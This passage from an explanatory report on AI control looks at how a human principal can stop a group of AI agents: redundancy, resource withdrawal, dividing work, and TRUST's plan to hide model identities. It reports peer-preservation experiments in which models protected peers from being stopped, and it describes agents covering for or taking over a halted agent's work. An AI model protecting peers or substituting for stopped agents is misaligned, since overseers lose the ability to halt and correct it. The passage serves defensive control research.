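Adding a second agent removes most of the accidental downtime and lowers the chance of a complete stop by only five percentage points. Adding a third lowers that chance by about the same amount again but improves reliability only a little. A designer can therefore keep much of the benefit of redundancy by having just two agents that can do the essential step, regardless of how many can do the other steps.

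Stopping everything instantly can do harm. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent in charge of heavy machinery might endanger people nearby if it let go of the controls, and that an agent told to take down a half-finished building might need to run for days. For services that must continue, Lu proposes having a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. This is also a takeover, but the principal has chosen it, and the replacement should receive only the work needed for safety.

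Withdrawing a resource that all the agents need, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, avoids having to find each agent. Lu explains that such controls can hold even against very capable agents because blocking a network connection doesn't require understanding what an agent plans to do with it. Similarly, checking whether a program is still running is easier than doing the program's work.

This kind of stop works only if the resource is essential and the agents have no other source of it. Harmless agents may need it too, so a principal who expects to use such a stop should give each task its own access from the start. She can then withdraw access for one task without cutting off the rest. Neither Lu's method nor this one can reverse what the agents have already done outside her systems.

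### Dividing the work

The principal could also reduce substitution before she needs to stop any agent. If the values of the agents' actions simply add up, Agrawal and colleagues' result applies: a group is corrigible whenever each of its members is. Halting one agent then removes its whole contribution, and the others have no reason to do more when the principal limits it.

The drawback of using agents that can't substitute for one another is that no agent can cover for a broken one. If five agents each serve a different customer and each independently breaks down on 5% of days, all five customers get served on only 77% of days. If any one agent could do all the work, customers would go unserved only when all five broke down at once.

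Tasks that look separate may together be worth more or less than the sum of their individual values. Five chapters of a report are complements if the report is useless without all of them, and an agent working alongside a complement can be less willing to wait for the human than it would be alone. Copies of one model can also do one another's work, even if they have different job titles. To keep them from becoming substitutes, the principal has to give them different access and make sure they can't share it.

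Even a perfect division would not stop an agent from protecting a peer whose work it does not need, as models did in the peer-preservation experiments.

### Hiding who a peer is

Dietrich proposes a way to prevent that kind of protection in TRUST, a system under development that rates political statements. Three agents score each statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable point of view, and a supervisor combines their scores. The supervisor can currently see which model each agent runs on. Dietrich would remove the names of models and their developers from everything the supervisor reads, and from the messages the agents exchange when they disagree and must rescore. The system would restore the names in its logs after the decision so that people could still audit the decision.

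The supervisor would still see each agent's role, because it needs the role to interpret a deliberately charitable score correctly. It might also recognise a model by its writing style. Dietrich thinks this is unlikely in texts of 100 to 300 words written for a fixed role, and suggests testing whether another model can identify the source of the texts more often than chance.

TRUST's remedy of hiding a model's name is untested, and the evidence on peer-preservation suggests that it may not address the main reason models protect their peers. Models protected a peer more when they had a friendly history with it, and hiding the peer's name would leave that history in place. Hiding past dealings, or having an agent with no such history do the assessment, might work better, but either would make it harder for agents to learn which colleagues do reliable work.

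Hiding agents' identities from one another also doesn't stop one agent from taking over another's task, since it can finish the task just as easily without knowing whose it was. The principal still needs a full list of which agent is which, because without one she can't tell which agents a stop order has to reach.
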